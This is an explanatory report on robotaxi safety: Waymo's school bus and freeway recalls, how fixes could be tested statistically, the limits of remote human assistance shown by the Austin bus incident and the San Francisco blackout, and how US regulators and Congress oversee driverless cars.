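Barmann wondered whether the cars recognise police without flashing lights. The software may have failed to identify the patrol cars, identified them but misread what they were doing, or taken them for two erratic drivers it should leave behind. The video doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

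A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the closure on US 101 and the traffic break, and noted that the corrective action after May had not prevented them. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

One of the two recalls that followed concerns closed freeway lanes. It has no software remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. This restriction is easy to verify by checking whether a car is on a freeway, but it doesn't improve how the cars handle cones.

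The other concerns people who direct traffic by hand, which Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, calls manual traffic control. Rivers describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo fixed before it filed the recall. As with the school buses, the cars could stop but didn't always wait until the order had ended.

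### Defining and testing a fix

Verifying a fix requires agreement on what counts as a failure. Waymo's school bus recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo in December 2025, uses a broader definition. It covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so or is just finishing, and passing a bus whenever its stop arm is out.

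The broader definition includes a car that never slows down, and one that drives on because a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could eliminate the original defect and still have these other violations. Engineers need narrow definitions to find causes, but regulators should judge the remedy by the broader one, because the danger to a child is the same whatever the cause.

To help find the cause of each incident, NHTSA also asked for video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its forecasts of other road users, along with a brief explanation of the system's decision. The agency could then check whether a car that passed a bus in December had again predicted that it was in the way. If so, the November fix had not corrected that error; otherwise, the fix may have worked and something else went wrong.

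Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the November fix, but violations continued. Developers tend to test for faults they already know about. An independent examiner could therefore test cars on a private set of scenes, such as a bus approached from a side street, a stop arm behind a parked truck, or an officer waving traffic past a bus. Once a scene exposes a failure, the developer will probably train on it, so the examiner would have to keep replacing scenes.

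The set also needs cases where the car should move. Otherwise a car that froze near every bus would pass every test, even though it might block a fire engine. Waymo had a good reason to teach its cars to get out of the way, and a fix that removed that ability could create a new hazard.

A company should rerun the same scenes after every software release, which engineers call regression testing. Waymo traced the school bus fault to a change in how its software predicted what other road users would do. A company that reran its bus tests only after changing the code for buses might have missed the fault.

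### How many buses are enough?

Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure to school buses because they include nights, weekends and summers, when few school buses run. In its letter, NHTSA asked for a better measure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. By the 3/n rule used earlier for deaths, it would need roughly 3,000 encounters without a violation. If one violation occurs, it would need about 4,700 encounters, and if two occur, about 6,300.

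A fleet that met 100 stopped buses each school day would need six school weeks to reach 3,000. This is far more practical than establishing a death rate. But a limit of one violation per 1,000 stopped buses isn't especially strict, since the same fleet could still commit a violation about every two weeks.

Software that meets the standard can also fail the test by bad luck. If the true rate were one violation in 2,000 encounters, the cars would have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 74%. A developer would therefore want its software to be far better than the threshold before starting the count.

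The calculation treats the encounters as independent, but they aren't if the same cars pass the same bus stop every morning. The three cars that entered one closure on US 101 ran the same kind of software and met the same cones, so they are closer to one failure than to three. Unusual layouts also need to be counted separately. If 2% of encounters resembled the side-street approach in Atlanta, 3,000 encounters would include only 60 such cases. If none of those 60 involved a violation, that would show only that the failure rate in such cases was below about 5%.

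As with fire scenes, the car's own log may leave out buses that the software didn't recognise, so the count needs another source. Koopman mentions that online tracking apps already give the positions of school buses. A regulator could compare those positions with the robotaxis' positions, then use the cameras on the buses to see what happened.

As with other rare situations, each major software update would restart the count unless regression tests justified carrying it over.

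### Do human drivers do better?

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but he reports that Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers from the start and have improved since. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass buses before it decided on the December recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

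The disagreement depends largely on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, and that count is missing. If the cars in Austin met 2,300, the 23 incidents there would mean one violation in 100 encounters; if they met 23,000, the rate would be one in 1,000. Without the count, Koopman's factor of ten justifies an investigation but isn't a measurement, and the public evidence for Waymo's claim to have been better all along is no stronger.

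Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. At the bus stop in Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, according to the NTSB. One stop isn't enough to estimate a rate, but the district's cameras could count how many robotaxis and human-driven vehicles stop and how many don't, which would give a fair comparison on the same streets.

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had injury crashes with pedestrians at one-twelfth of the human rate, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That rate matters for the overall harm the cars cause, but it doesn't answer Koopman, whose estimate concerns stop arms rather than crashes.

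Koopman also cites Austin's experience with human drivers, only 2% of whom offend again after its cameras catch them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because one person meets far fewer buses than a fleet does. Still, a ticket seems enough to change most people's behaviour, while Waymo's cars kept passing buses after many tickets and a software update.

### When should the cars stand down?

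A stand-down rule sets in advance how many failures will make a company withdraw its cars from a situation and what evidence will let them return. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May entries. But it refused Austin's request to stop driving during school bus hours, according to Koopman, though its cars were still committing violations.

Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise ride with human drivers, who crash more often. That is a reasonable objection to withdrawing the whole service, but a weaker one to the narrower measures Koopman suggests, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or routing them away from buses. With safety drivers, the cars could still encounter buses, so Waymo could keep collecting the evidence it needs to end the restriction. California's freeway order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to KQED, so Waymo may have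 to collect much of its evidence at closures in other states, on test tracks or in simulation.

Koopman proposes something like the points system for human licences, in which repeated violations would mean that the cars must stop operating or that the situation is excluded from their operational design domain (ODD). For example, two violations within 3,000 bus encounters could require safety drivers during school hours. A fleet with a true rate of one violation per 1,000 encounters would have about an 80% chance of triggering this rule, compared with about 4% for a fleet with a rate of one per 10,000.

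The company could remove the safety drivers after the new software had passed the examiner's private tests and completed 3,000 supervised encounters without a violation. Every time a safety driver had to brake to keep the car from passing a bus would have to count as a violation, because otherwise the drivers' skill would make the software look fixed.

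## What can remote human helpers catch, and what can they get wrong?

A safety driver can brake before a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, but a company that puts one in every car still has to pay drivers. Most human help for driverless cars therefore comes from people in offices, sometimes on another continent.

### Four kinds of human oversight

| Kind | Where the person is | What the person can do | Main weakness |
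|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | In the car | Take over or stop the car | Attention drifts when the car rarely needs help |
| Remote assistance | In an office | Answer questions, suggest a path | The person joins in the middle of a scene and sees only what the car sends |
| Remote driving | In an office | Steer, brake and accelerate | The person sees the street late, and the commands arrive later still |
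| Fleet supervision | In an office | Send out, reroute, park or recall many cars | One bad decision can affect the whole fleet |

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office later published their replies. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff can advise its trucks but can't drive them. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar limits.

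Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't drive faster than 10 mph. But elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla wrote that the car must be stationary before an operator takes control. The company wants operators to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the fire brigade.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

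### How a question becomes an action

Waymo's reply describes the usual sequence. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when it finds a situation ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path, on average within "a matter of seconds". The ADS stays in control throughout, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives. If the question is still unresolved, the ADS decides whether to use the agent's answer. The agent then waits in a pool for a request from another car.

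The ADS formally has authority over the driving at every point. But when a car is waiting only for a remote agent's answer, that answer may determine what the car does next.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 that morning, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

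The Waymo car then sent the agent in Michigan the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car's first decision was correct, so the human answer made the outcome worse. The question may be partly to blame, because "no" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off or that the agent couldn't make them out. The car received only that one word, which removed its reason for waiting. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer.

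The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. A wrong "yes" makes the car wait a little longer than necessary, while a wrong "no" may lead it to drive into the path of a child. A system that gives both answers the same weight does not account for this difference.

How much weight a car's software should give a remote agent's "no" depends on what the car's own sensors show. Suppose agents answer correctly 99% of the time, and the software estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active. A "no" lowers that chance to about 2%. If the software had started at 99%, a "no" should lower it only to 50%, and the car should stay where it is. The NTSB hasn't published how confident Waymo's software was.

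### Why the power to reject advice didn't help

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would refuse dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter it. This kind of check works because the car can compare the path with its own view of the street.

In Austin, the agent supplied a fact instead. The car had requested help because its software couldn't confidently determine that fact, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. A collision check probably wouldn't have caught the error either, since the car's lane was clear. The ability to reject advice therefore protects well against a bad path but poorly against a wrong description of the scene.

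Developers could let a "yes" keep the car waiting but require a "no" to be confirmed by a second agent, or by the car's own sensors over the next few seconds. They could also give agents a "can't tell" button. A second agent would see the same pictures, though, so glare on the lens could mislead both. A second opinion also takes more staff time, which becomes a serious problem when many cars need help at once.

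### What the companies disclosed

Markey's staff analysed the replies, along with some later correspondence, in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
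| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

No company disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material", because so many are resolved without an answer, and withheld the details as trade secrets. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages show that the kind of help its cars need has changed, but they don't show how often the cars need help.

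Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. An average ride lasts roughly 16 minutes, so the agents can't be secretly driving the cars. But if a typical question takes a few seconds, they could still answer many per ride.

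Waymo was the only company with staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk. Waymo replied that these agents train on local road rules and requalify every six months, and that only its American staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

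The Austin incident is poor evidence against using overseas staff, because the agent was in Michigan, though it is reasonable to want agents to know American school bus laws. Markey is preparing a bill that would set standards for where remote staff are located, their qualifications, delays and reporting. Rules on location and delay would probably not have prevented the agent's mistake.

### Why delay matters more for remote driving

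A car at 25 mph covers 11.2 metres a second. If its video reached a remote driver 250 milliseconds late, the driver would see the street as it was when the car was about 2.8 metres further back. With a 150-millisecond delay, the distance would be about 1.7 metres. If commands also took 250 milliseconds to reach the car, it would travel about 5.6 metres before it responded, plus another 11.2 if the driver needed a second to react.

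Transmission delay matters much less at low speed. During a half-second delay, a car travels about 2.2 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, and less than half a metre at 2 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard setting a similar threshold for remote assistance.

When a stationary car sends a question to a remote agent, half a second of transmission delay adds little to an exchange that already takes several seconds. The delay matters only if the scene changes in the meantime, for example if a bus puts out its stop arm just after the car takes the picture the agent sees. Zoox said in its reply that its robotaxi wouldn't act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality.

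Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the Austin agent outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation. Three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before it sent its question, so the bus's signals had probably been active for much longer than a fraction of a second.

### Attention and awareness

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, which is what a safety monitor has to do. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% to 15% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Uber's operator in Tempe, who was looking down shortly before the crash, had a similarly monotonous job.

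Remote assistance largely avoids this problem because agents respond to requests instead of watching a car for hours. But when a request arrives, they haven't been following the scene. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long, and asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were. Their reconstructions improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of the other cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

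An agent can see whether a bus's lights are flashing without understanding the whole scene, so answering the Austin question probably takes less time than this. These times are more relevant to an agent who has to suggest a path through moving traffic.

Rarity may matter more for questions like the one in Austin. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Agents may get used to answering "no" if nearly all the buses they see have inactive signals. Waymo hasn't published the proportion, so this is only a possible explanation.

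Working conditions for remote staff vary widely. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and requires agents who make a mistake to retrain before returning to live work. Waymo also scores agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring speed makes sense when a car may be blocking a lane, but it could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly.

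### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo said that cars wait until an agent handles their request. It counted 829 vehicles that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

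Such a system can fall behind quickly. As a rough calculation, if all 829 cars asked a question at the same moment, with 70 agents on duty and each question taking 30 seconds, the last car would wait about six minutes. If every car had to ask again at each dark junction, a trip through ten of them would take about an hour. Far fewer cars would have asked at once, but the agents also served other cities, and every waiting car could block others that then needed help too.

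San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes. The authority also counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figure of 829. The authority may have counted some cars more than once, since nine months later Bloomberg estimated Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at only a little over 1,200.

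Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of the backlog, but engineers had also designed the cars to wait for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane while it waits, in a way a human driver wouldn't. At Level 3, the system may still rely on a person to respond.

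Several companies told Markey that their vehicles reach a safe state if they lose contact with remote staff. The blackout exposed a different problem, in which nobody is free to answer even though the connection may be working. A company could set a time limit after which the car treats an unanswered question like a lost connection and pulls over, but hundreds of cars would still need somewhere to stop.

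Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing that the company can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars don't have to request help at each dark signal (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should greatly reduce the number of requests, but one unsuitable instruction could reach every car. In December, for example, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where an instruction to treat the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

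### Jams that an answer can't clear

More questions from the cars and faster answers from remote helpers wouldn't have solved every stoppage. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. KQED reported that more than 30 had blocked the only parking area for the show. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road* cites people who spent over three hours stuck behind the company's cars.

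A remote agent can't recharge a battery or clear a crowded street. It would have been more useful to limit the number of cars near the waterfront beforehand, or to call back those with low batteries. Those decisions are the job of fleet supervision, which could have planned for the event because it had been on the calendar all year.

In Wuhan, China, the failure began with the cars when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries.

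The surge of requests came from passengers. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. The car's emergency button didn't help him, and his calls to the number on its screen kept cutting off. Calls to the traffic police also surged, so the public emergency line served as a backup for the company's line.

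A high ratio of staff to cars would help with some of these problems. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. Waymo's figures work out to one for every 43. Even one operator for every three cars might not have helped in Wuhan if the same fault had cut the cars off from their remote operators. Companies also need a way to reach passengers that doesn't depend on the driving system, and enough field crews to move cars by hand.

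### How outsiders could judge remote help

A company could report how often its cars request remote help per 1,000 miles, the share of requests answered before the automated driving system resolved the situation itself, and the share in which the answer changed what the car did. Regulators would have to define these terms, and shared definitions would address May Mobility's objection that the numbers aren't comparable. Companies could give regulators the most sensitive figures in confidence.

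The agents' accuracy must be tested separately. An examiner could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, without telling them which ones were tests. As with the encounters with stopped buses, the agents would have to judge about 3,000 scenes without a mistake to show an error rate below one in 1,000. Active bus signals would have to be about as rare in the test scenes as they are in real work. If half of the test buses had their stop arms out, the agents would be more alert than usual and the score would overstate their usual accuracy.

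The examiner should then feed some wrong answers to the driving software in simulation. If the car has a clear view of a stop arm and an agent says "no", the car should remain stopped. A company that says its cars reject bad advice could report how often they passed this test, with separate rates for wrong facts and unsafe paths.

Companies should report their longest response times as well as their averages, because averages would show little about a blackout. They should also report how many cars spent those longest waits in a live lane. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles it has per remote worker.

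Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Koopman's view that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A practical test would replay the questions from 20 December to a normal shift of agents and measure the queue. A second test could cut off all communication between the simulated cars and the office, and count how many cars still got out of the way of a fire engine.

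## How do US regulators oversee driverless cars?

Federal and state bodies in the US divide oversight of driverless cars, so whether one of them could order tests like these depends on what the tests cover.

### Who controls what

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't require them. In March 2026 it recommended that NHTSA regulate Level 2 systems, after two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied on them too heavily. NHTSA had not responded by June, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

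Driverless cars blur the division between federal regulation of vehicles and state licensing of drivers, because the driving system is part of the vehicle. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) classes an automated driving system (ADS) as "motor vehicle equipment", which puts it under federal defect law along with brakes and headlamps. But a state can still refuse to allow the system to drive on its roads, much as it can refuse a person a licence.

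### Self-certification

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every applicable federal safety standard, and no federal official approves the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates if a certified car appears not to comply.

This works reasonably well for parts such as brakes, because the standard sets a stopping distance that anyone with a test track can measure. But no federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so the company has nothing to certify about the driving. A company that installs an ADS in a car with ordinary controls can certify the car in the usual way and needs no federal permission to run it without a driver. Waymo's current fleet falls under this rule.

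### Standards written for human drivers

Cars without ordinary controls are harder to certify. Federal standards are based on the assumption that a driver needs to see out, so they require equipment such as windscreen wipers and mirrors. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the rules don't require a steering wheel but refer to one indirectly.

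During 2026, NHTSA proposed changing its standards so that cars no human can drive would no longer need a visible gear indicator, wipers or a windscreen defroster. A proposal of 26 June would also remove the requirement for a hand or foot brake control, but the cars would still have to meet the same stopping distances. In September, the agency said it hoped to finish these updates "in the coming months" and that the existing standards applied until then.

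The brake proposal doesn't cover whether a car brakes when it should, which NHTSA calls "an independent question". A robotaxi that could stop within the required distance but never braked for pedestrians would meet the standard. These changes make it easier to build cars without controls but add no check on how the cars drive.

### Zoox's exemption

Until the standards change, a company can ask NHTSA for a temporary Part 555 exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Cruise sought an exemption for a shuttle without a steering wheel but never received it, according to InsideEVs.

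NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox's September 2025 application to exempt its robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and window glass. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles into commercial service each year, or 5,000 in total. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 for the whole two years, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the limit as annual. Zoox had 105 robotaxis in July 2026, so the cap won't restrict it soon, although its owner, Amazon, eventually hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year.

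The exemption's conditions resemble a federal driving licence. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the software matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops and keep all its remote operators in the United States, and it may not sell the vehicles to the public. Morrison said NHTSA can "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues", according to Carrier Management (2026).

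NHTSA can impose these conditions on Zoox because its vehicle lacks ordinary controls and therefore needs an exemption. Waymo has about 40 times as many cars and employs about half of its remote agents in the Philippines, but it needs no exemption, so NHTSA can't use one to impose the same conditions. It would make more sense to base the strictness of oversight on a fleet's size and driving record than on whether its cars have steering wheels.

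The exemption also isn't a finding that the software drives safely. Morrison was confident that Zoox's equipment exceeded the standards, but said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". Zoox's recall over heavy smoke came the same month.

NHTSA expects that exemptions may become unnecessary once it revises its standards. Its list of current and planned revisions covers seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption but not the one on window glass, so Zoox might still need an exemption from that standard.

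### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla certified that the Cybercab complies with federal safety standards rather than seeking an exemption, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. By the next day, NHTSA had opened an audit covering about 1,000 of the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). The agency is examining Tesla's technical data and whether the company decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

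Tesla plans to build millions of Cybercabs, which it couldn't do under an exemption limited to 2,500 a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla could gain a huge advantage over Zoox if NHTSA doesn't challenge its certification.

Tesla has a reasonable argument that a rule about what a driver sees in a mirror has no purpose in a car without a driver. But Zoox also certified its own robotaxi in 2022, and NHTSA did not accept the certification. The agency's inspectors examined two of the vehicles and reported several apparent violations in December 2024. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations only, on condition that it remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met all the standards.

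Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the Tesla investigation was probably a sign that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). The Zoox precedent suggests that Tesla may lose, but more than a year and a half passed between Zoox's certification and the inspection report. Tesla could add many cars if its case takes as long.

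If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could still apply for an exemption. In July the agency announced a rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles a company has already built. But Tesla would then have to accept the annual cap. Either way, the dispute is about the car's equipment and won't settle whether its software drives well.

### What companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of its Standing General Order took effect in June 2025. It applies to crashes in which the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

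| What happened | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days of learning of the crash |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
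| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report |
| The car passed a stopped school bus or entered a closed road without a crash | No report |

A company may have to report a crash even if its automated car touched nothing, for example if the car's sudden braking allegedly made two other cars collide. The company must report allegations without waiting to confirm them. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems.

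The table's last row shows a serious gap, and Waymo's school bus and freeway violations are examples of it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected a proposal to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. That objection is reasonable for reporting every near miss, since companies would have to decide what counts as one, but it's weaker for reporting a short list of serious traffic violations, such as passing a bus while its stop arm is out.

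NHTSA also declined to collect mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It rejected independent verification of the reports, mainly because this would delay them and add to companies' work, but it does check police reports, complaints and the news for crashes that companies have left out.

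Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Without the software version, outsiders can't use the reports to tell whether crashes increased after an update.

A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost about $836,000. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports of the San Francisco crash.

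The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, and the agency plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. Carmakers and safety advocates want different things from that regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes, but NHTSA refused. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting "essential" to the agency's work.

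### Defects and recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer gives notice that its product has a safety defect and offers a free remedy. The law defines a defect by the risk it creates, so NHTSA can act against bad driving software even though it has no standard for good driving. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas. According to Covington, the agency said the crashes involved the software's "competence" in changing lanes, responding to other vehicles, and handling stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA found the pattern in crash reports and video, which is how the reporting system is meant to work.

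Companies start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from an investigation. A company must notify NHTSA once it has learned of a defect and decided in good faith that the defect affects safety. Waymo made that decision about its school bus fault ten weeks after the first known case.

Software recalls can be fast. Waymo updated its whole fleet for the bus fault in 12 days, whereas owners of ordinary cars may take years to bring them in for repair, if they ever do. However, NHTSA doesn't test a software fix before the company installs it. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's bus fix almost a year after the update.

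### Towards rules on driving behaviour

In June, NHTSA withdrew a Biden-era plan for a voluntary oversight programme. The agency noted that few companies seemed likely to join, and that safety advocates thought a voluntary programme would be too weak. A month later, it set out plans for binding rules on how automated vehicles drive.

Morrison told Bloomberg that NHTSA would start by asking the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs and how to test them. He wants final rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE to gather data for the standards. The project could run until mid-2029, so the agency may have to write its rules before the work is complete.

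The rules must also be objective, so that a manufacturer can, in Morrison's words, "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That makes private test scenes harder to use, because a developer couldn't be certain of passing scenes it hadn't seen. NHTSA could reduce this conflict by publishing the full range of test conditions, such as bus positions, speeds and lighting, and then choosing combinations at random. A developer would know everything its cars had to handle but couldn't tune the software to a few fixed tests.

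NHTSA is updating its nonbinding safety guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover remote assistance, encounters with emergency crews and what a car does after a crash, all areas where driverless cars have failed.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills in the House of Representatives would change this system. None was law by mid-November 2026.

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress |
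|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Safety cases for automated vehicles, a national store of crash data, permission to leave out manual controls, limits on state rules | Passed a subcommittee 12 to 11 in February |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Safety cases and crash reporting for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, with remote staff based in the United States | Passed the transportation committee 62 to 2 in May |
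| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | A one-year deadline for decisions on exemptions and a review of safety standards every four years | Passed the energy and commerce committee 48 to 1 |

The SELF DRIVE Act matters most for robotaxis. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, and that an industry group representing Waymo supported it while unions opposed it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against the draft but still expected the parties to agree on a bill.

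The truck provisions in a $580 billion transport bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that title, only a committee had passed the bill. The standard would be stricter than UL 4600, which lets the developer define acceptable risk, but regulators would still have to decide whether to compare the vehicle with an average driver or a careful one.

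Congress has moved slowly. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that in July the full House put off its vote on the transport bill until after the August recess. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners were still petitioning Democrats in mid-November to abandon it. Any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

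### California and Texas

In California, a company needs one kind of permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The commission's rules are written for vehicles with drivers. Zoox (2025) had to ask for relief from a rule that each driver inspect and report on the vehicle's horn, wipers and mirrors, because its robotaxi has no wipers or mirrors.

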